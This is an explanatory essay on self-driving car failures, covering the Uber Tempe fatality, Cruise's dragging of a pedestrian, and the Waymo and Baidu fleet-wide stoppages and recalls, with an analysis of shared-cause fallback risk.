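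On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself with an operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

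| Time before impact | Speed | What the software concluded or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | Radar detected the pedestrian, whom the software classed as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 s | 72 km/h | Unknown object, standing still |
| 4.2–2.7 s | 72 km/h | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 s | 72 km/h | Bicycle, standing still |
| 2.5 s | 72 km/h | Bicycle, travelling along the next lane |
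| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | Bicycle in the car's path, too late to steer around; began a one-second wait |
| 0.2 s | 65 km/h | Wait ended; sounded an alert and planned to slow gently |
| 0.02 s | 63 km/h | Operator took the steering wheel |

The small drop in speed was not a reaction to the pedestrian. The car was slowing for a planned right turn.

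Detection took 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds, although the sensors had found the pedestrian at the start. The software estimated where an object was going partly from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It therefore repeatedly treated someone walking steadily across the road as a new object. The software also did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, even though Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and their operators regularly met people doing so.

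Uber designed the one-second wait, which it called action suppression, to guard against false halts. The wait began whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, while the operator was supposed to take over. If the car could still avoid the collision afterwards, it braked as hard as its limits allowed. If it couldn't, it only sounded an alert and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard solely to reduce the force of an impact.

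Uber had some reason to worry about unnecessary braking. Its self-driving test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents over the previous year and a half, and in 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. The NTSB did not report how many of those 25 followed a false alarm.

The wait attracted much of the blame, but removing it would not have been enough. At 70 km/h, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 1.4 seconds' warning to stop, and the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. The limit on how quickly braking could increase was a further obstacle, since the car would have taken 1.4 seconds just to reach full braking. The NTSB's speeds allow a rough estimate of what immediate braking would have achieved:

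| Response 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 63 km/h |
| Brake at once, with Uber's limit of 5 m/s² per second | 56 km/h |
| Brake at once, with a limit of 20 m/s² per second | 37 km/h |

The last row shows the limit that Uber adopted after the crash. Under that limit, the car would have hit the pedestrian with just over a third of its actual kinetic energy.

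Slowing down can also be enough for a car to miss someone who is walking out of its path. Volvo simulated how the car's factory-fitted automatic emergency braking (AEB) would have responded to 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 of them and hit at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a track test by the British organisation Thatcham Research, a standard XC90 also either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially.

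That system was off during the crash because Uber's car disabled it in self-driving mode. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Uber solved both engineering problems after the crash. Until then, it had replaced an automatic brake with one that was weaker in some respects, and it relied on a person to compensate.

The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down from about six seconds before impact until one second before. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had 1.9 seconds to start braking after coming out of the preceding curve, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor supervision as a contributing factor. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of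 operators in each car from two to one. The software gave no alert when the one-second wait began, and its alert 0.2 seconds before impact came too late to react to.

Braking was clearly the right response here. Uber later removed the wait, kept objects' earlier positions and let the car brake hard to soften an impact. It reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h) on a one-mile loop, so this is weak evidence about false alarms at the speed of the Tempe crash.

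### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw the pedestrian in front of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find out why the robotaxi behaved as it did, and Cruise (2024) published a redacted version of the review in a regulatory filing. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined its timings with those in a law firm's report:

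| Time from the robotaxi's first contact | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 s before | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| 0.78 s before | The pedestrian lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| 0.25 s before | The robotaxi's software orders braking and steering |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits the pedestrian at 30 km/h |
| 1.78 s after | It stops with the pedestrian underneath |
| 1.83 s after | It starts to pull over |
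| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see it moving |
| 5.8 s after | A wheel-speed check detects a problem and orders a stop |
| 8.8 s after | It stops for good, having dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) |

The robotaxi was right to stop at first, but it ended that stop after a twentieth of a second. Its software decided whether to stay put or pull over based on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Just before the collision, the laser sensors that tracked objects detected only the pedestrian's raised leg. The software then classified the crash as a side impact, which called for pulling over rather than the emergency stop required after a frontal collision.

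A second error, in the robotaxi's map, contributed. The map marked the edge of the outermost lane incorrectly. The robotaxi was already in that lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end, and with a correct map it would probably have stayed still despite the first error.

The dragging ended when a crude check, separate from the main software that had failed, found that one wheel's rotation did not match the others. This check did not recognise a person either. It took four seconds to trigger and another three to bring the robotaxi to rest. Without it, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

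Koopman and Exponent disagree about whether the robotaxi could have avoided the first impact. Exponent thought it might not have been able to, even by reacting when the Nissan hit the pedestrian. Koopman argues that a collision in the next lane is itself a reason to slow down, and that the software had predicted that the paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian would cross without accounting for a possible collision. Exponent's figures support Koopman's view. It calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before contact would have been early enough, which left the robotaxi about 2.1 seconds to respond after the Nissan's collision, a long time for a computer though very little for a human driver at night.

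Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would have investigated before driving on. Koopman likewise recommends that after any detected collision the car wait briefly for remote staff, and that it not move until the system has located every nearby pedestrian, including anyone underneath the car. Blocking a lane for a minute or two does much less harm than dragging someone. Koopman suspects that Cruise's designers had become too eager to clear the lane because the company's robotaxis had been criticised for blocking streets.

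Stopping the rest of the fleet took far longer. Remote contractors saw the collision and the car pulling over within seconds, but Cruise's incident team first classified the crash as minor. A message that the car had dragged the pedestrian reached the wider company only about six hours later. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because regulators accused the company of not telling them about the dragging. Cruise stopped its driverless cars across the country two days later.

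Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered 950 copies of the driving software and estimated that the fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If the fleet drove a million miles in the 24 days before the pause, the chance of a second such collision was about 1% to 10%. Cruise's updated software would have kept the car stationary on 2 October.

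### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's robotaxis blocked streets because they waited for remote staff, which Cruise's robotaxi had not done two years earlier. According to AP's *Waymos Caused Chaos During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), some Waymo cars switched on their hazard lights and stopped before an intersection, while others stopped in the middle of one and forced drivers to swerve around them.

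The cars may have been working as designed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but occasionally ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The blackout produced many such requests at once, and cars waited in the street while staff worked through the backlog.

Uncertainty at a dark signal therefore triggered the stops, and each car probably stopped quickly. The long delay was in starting again. Asking for confirmation is a sensible precaution on an ordinary day, when one car may lose a few seconds at one broken signal, but it works badly when hundreds of signals fail together. Human drivers were crossing the same intersections, so a working car had little reason to stay in the middle of one.

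Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. The count shows that the cars could usually handle one without trouble, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because Waymo did not say how many attempts ended in a blocked street. If 200 did, the cars would have succeeded about 97% of the time and still blocked streets in 200 places during the outage.

The mobile network may also have contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout disrupted mobile service, which the cars need to reach remote staff. Waymo mentioned only the backlog in its explanation. Either problem leaves a car waiting for an answer, but hiring more staff would fix only the backlog.

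Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city and suspended the service that evening. It told the fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication. It later began a software update that gives cars more information about regional power cuts. A car with data showing that the whole district is dark should need to send fewer queries about individual signals. The update would not necessarily help with a different widespread event, such as an earthquake that blocks streets with debris. Axios raised the possibility that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could then block emergency vehicles.

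### Baidu in Wuhan, March 2026

The largest of these stoppages had no obvious outside cause. On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan and could not move. Reuters (2026) reported that a traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more. Some passengers were stranded for hours, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026).

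The website EVMagz reported that some of the cars stopped on elevated highways, where traffic moves fast and passengers can't step out onto a pavement. Police began receiving calls at about 9 p.m. and reported no injuries, but that does not show that stopping there was safe.

On the first day, Wuhan police attributed the stoppage to a "system failure" and said that the investigation was continuing. That rules out a blackout or a traffic jam as the main cause, but leaves open whether the fault was in the cars, in Baidu's central computers or in the link between them. Customer-service staff told Chinese media early on that the problem involved network abnormalities, but they may not have known the cause. Baidu had not confirmed their explanation when regulators froze new permits.

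The remedy depends on the cause. If the cars lost their network connection, their own sensors and brakes should still have worked, and the failure was that they stopped in the road instead of driving to the kerb. If a central computer sent a faulty command or update, the cars needed a way to reject it. A fault in the cars' own driving software is harder to deal with because it could also prevent them from pulling over, so they would need a separate backup that could still steer.

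The authorities froze new permits, which prevented robotaxi companies from adding vehicles, starting new trials or entering new cities, according to people cited by EVwire, a trade news site. Baidu's service in Wuhan was also suspended. Government ministries told cities with self-driving trials to carry out full safety reviews. The Edge Singapore noted that this was at least the second time an incident involving Baidu had led regulators to pause new permits.

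A freeze on permits keeps the number of exposed cars from rising while investigators work, but it does not make the cars already on the road less likely to stop together. China's new mandatory standard deals more directly with where a car stops, though it does not take effect until 2027.

### When one cause stops many cars

Engineers usually judge a fallback by what happens to one car. Stopping in the lane may be acceptable if other traffic can get past and a recovery crew will arrive soon. Both assumptions can fail when many cars stop for the same reason.

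Suppose a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis drives round the clock. Each car has a fault of its own once every 1,000 hours and stops in its lane. Ten recovery crews are on duty, and each needs half an hour to reach and move a car. The table compares these separate faults with one shared fault a year that stops a tenth of the fleet.

| | Separate faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Stops in a year | 8,760 | 100 |
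| Most cars stopped at the same time | About 5 | 100 |
| Longest wait for a crew to clear a car | Half an hour | Five hours |

The shared fault adds only about 1% to the annual number of stops, so a regulator looking at stops per mile would hardly notice it. But it blocks about 20 times as many places at once as are blocked at the worst moment of an ordinary year. The real wait could be even longer, because crews have to drive through the traffic that the stopped cars are holding up.

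Shared causes are hard to avoid because companies deliberately give a fleet's cars the same software, maps and remote staff. This also lets a company correct a mistake in every car at once. Human drivers make more varied mistakes and don't rely on one office for advice, so a blackout doesn't normally stop a hundred of them together. The simulated trading agents that all sold after one false headline had a similar weakness.

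Several measures could reduce the danger, though none covers every cause:

- A company can install new software on a few cars first, which limits how many a bad update can stop. This does nothing about a power cut.
- Cars can carry a backup that reaches the kerb without remote help or a network connection. It will not work if the backup shares the fault.
- The company can set a trigger for the fleet as a whole, such as the number of unanswered requests for help. When the number passes a threshold, the fleet stops accepting passengers, and cars that still work park before they get stuck.

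A false halt of the last kind would only lose some fares and cause some delays, so the threshold can be low. Waymo's 20 December order to park had the same effect, but it came after cars had blocked streets.

But sometimes the whole fleet should stop, as Cruise's case shows. If one car drags a pedestrian after a collision and the others might do the same, leaving them in service is also a risk. The company then has to take them off the road without stranding them, by letting each finish its trip or drive to a parking place.

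### Waymo's recalls and freeway suspension, November 2026

In November 2026 Waymo faced the opposite failure, in which cars kept going when they should have stopped or turned away. After repeated incidents around roadworks, California called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard" and banned them from its freeways (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips nationwide. It had been offering them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

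Days later, Waymo issued two safety recalls, one for cars that entered closed freeway lanes and the other for cars that did not stay stopped when police were directing traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, Waymo's entire driverless fleet.

A closed lane is a difficult trigger to detect because the road may still look drivable. The closure is marked by cones, a sign or a parked lorry, which roadworkers may have arranged differently the night before. A mistake can also put people on foot in front of a car moving at freeway speed. An emergency brake that activates only when the car is on a collision course would react too late to keep it out of the lane.

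The second defect was that cars failed to stay stopped. They had apparently responded to the officer at first and then moved off too soon. This resembles Cruise's second movement, although the consequences were very different. At an ordinary junction, a car can go when the light is green or there is a gap in traffic. When an officer is directing traffic, the car has to ignore both and wait for a new signal from the officer, who may be facing another way or talking to someone else.

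Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes. That is a small number for a fleet of this size, and Waymo argues that its cars crash far less often than human drivers. A fleet with a low average crash rate can still have a particular weakness near roadworks. The recall covered every car, including any that had not yet encountered a closed lane, because they all had the same weakness.

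The freeway suspension also applied to the whole fleet, but it was much safer than the halts in San Francisco and Wuhan. The cars could still drive on city streets, so none had to stop in traffic to comply. Passengers lost some time on longer routes. Hale reported that on 28 November Waymo still had no final fix for the closed-lane defect and its cars were staying off freeways.
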